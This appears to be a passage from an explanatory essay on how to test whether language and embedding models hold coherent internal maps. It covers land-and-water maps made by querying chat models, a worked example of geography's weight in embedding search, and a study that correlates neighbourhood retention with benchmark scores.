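Vafa and colleagues also tested large language models on puzzles about where three people are sitting. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle, but its compression score was only 0.21. Beckmann and colleagues' results make the meaning of this low score less clear. GPT-4 may lack a coherent representation of the seating, or it may have one and apply it unreliably. Outside researchers can't inspect its hidden states to determine which.

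### Maps of land and water

The maps in *How Does A Blind Model See The Earth* (2025) look much more encouraging. Henry gave chat models one pair of coordinates at a time and asked whether the location was over land or water. If a model gave "Land" a probability of 0.6 and "Water" 0.2, the point got a value of 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. With one point every two degrees, a map takes 16,200 questions. When a model's probabilities weren't available, henry usually asked each question four times.

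The smallest model, a version of Qwen 2.5 with 500 million parameters, answered "land" everywhere. At 7 billion parameters, rough continents appeared, and the best large models produced recognisable coastlines. Henry deliberately did not score the maps. A score would need a baseline, since always answering "water" is correct for about 71% of the Earth's surface.

Readers of the post disagreed about what the maps show. Some suspected the models had memorised coordinates from sources such as Wikipedia. Henry replied that memorised places would produce spots of land around cities, while the smaller models drew large, smooth blobs. But a model that had memorised some coordinates and guessed the rest from the nearest ones would draw smooth blobs too. One commenter noted that if 12° and 14° east are both land at some latitude, 13° probably is as well.

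The maps are also a much easier test of coherence than the taxi routes. A set of routes can imply a city that couldn't exist, because streets have to connect. Even an inaccurate land-and-water map is coherent, because any pattern of land and water could exist on some planet.

A commenter suggested testing a model for contradictions by asking whether a point a certain distance north and east of Paris is on land or water. Researchers could then ask the same question using the point's coordinates. If the model gave the same wrong answers both ways, it would probably be drawing on one map for names, distances and coordinates. Different answers would suggest that it stores these facts separately or has trouble with the arithmetic.

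The maps can also understate what a model has learned. Another commenter pointed out that a person might draw a good map of the world from memory and still struggle to answer questions about latitude and longitude.

### What "use" means for an embedding model

A text embedding model produces embeddings rather than answers to questions, and a search engine or another program compares them with other embeddings. The program uses the geographic information in an embedding if that information changes the results of the comparisons.

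Suppose all embeddings have length one, and split each into its projection onto the geographic directions, $u_g$, and the rest, $u_r$. The two parts are at right angles, so the similarity of two texts is

$$u \cdot v = u_g \cdot v_g + u_r \cdot v_r$$

Here are invented values for a search for "hotels in Lyon":

| Document | Geographic part | Rest | Similarity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hotels in Grenoble | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
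| Hotels in Lisbon | 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Museums in Lyon | 0.06 | 0.60 | 0.66 |

Without the geographic part, the two hotel pages would tie, so geography affects the ranking. But it only decides between pages that match the topic equally well. If the Lisbon page matched the wording slightly better, at 0.85 instead of 0.80, it would rank first.

A linear probe wouldn't reveal how small the geographic part of an embedding is, because it can multiply a tiny coordinate by a large weight. Cosine similarity counts the coordinate at its actual size, so an embedding model can do very well on a probe and still be poor at finding nearby places. Recovery without labels is closer to actual use because it depends on the same distances as search.

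To test directly whether a search uses the map, researchers can delete the geographic directions from the embeddings, repeat the search and compare the results with those from deleting random directions of equal variance. If geographic searches get worse and others don't, the search was using the map. Researchers can do this with commercial models because it requires only the output vectors.

### Whether preserved structure predicts usefulness

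If recovery tests measure something useful, models that preserve more structure should do better at practical tasks. Myntti, Kanerva and colleagues (2026), in *Structure Retention in Embedding Spaces as a Predictor of Benchmark Performance*, examined this link for 25 embedding models. They took pairs of texts, such as a sentence and its translation, and measured how many of their ten nearest neighbours the two texts share. They then correlated this "neighbourhood retention" with the models' scores on five tasks from MTEB, a standard benchmark for embedding models.

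| Paired texts | Rank correlation with task score |
| --- | --- |
| Sentences and translations, ten languages | 0.89 to 0.97 |
| School science questions and answers | 0.89 |
| Web questions and answers, 13 languages | 0.62 to 0.95 |
| Documents and summaries | 0.64 |
| Statements and contradictions, four languages | −0.23 to 0.39 |

There are two reasons to expect these high correlations. First, the translation task requires a model to find the right translation among thousands of sentences. A model that gave each sentence the same vector as its translation would get a perfect score, and each sentence would have the same neighbours as its translation. Second, some of the 25 models are English-only, so they should do badly on both measures when the other language is Finnish or Japanese. This alone would produce a strong correlation.

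The weak result for contradictions fits this explanation. Models score higher on contradictions when they keep the two texts apart, so sharing neighbours doesn't help.

Myntti and colleagues also measured how strongly the differences between paired texts are concentrated in a few directions. For English and Greek sentences, this concentration correlated with the translation score at 0.90. The correlation fell to 0.22 when they paired each English sentence with a random Greek one. It therefore depended on the match between individual sentences and their translations, rather than on a general difference between the two languages.

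The neighbourhood retention study describes its analysis as correlational, and it doesn't cover maps or timelines. Neighbourhood retention compares two sets of embeddings, while a recovery test compares embeddings with known facts. To find out whether a good map predicts good geographic search, researchers would have to score both for the same models and account for the models' general quality, because a better model could easily score higher on both without one depending on the other.
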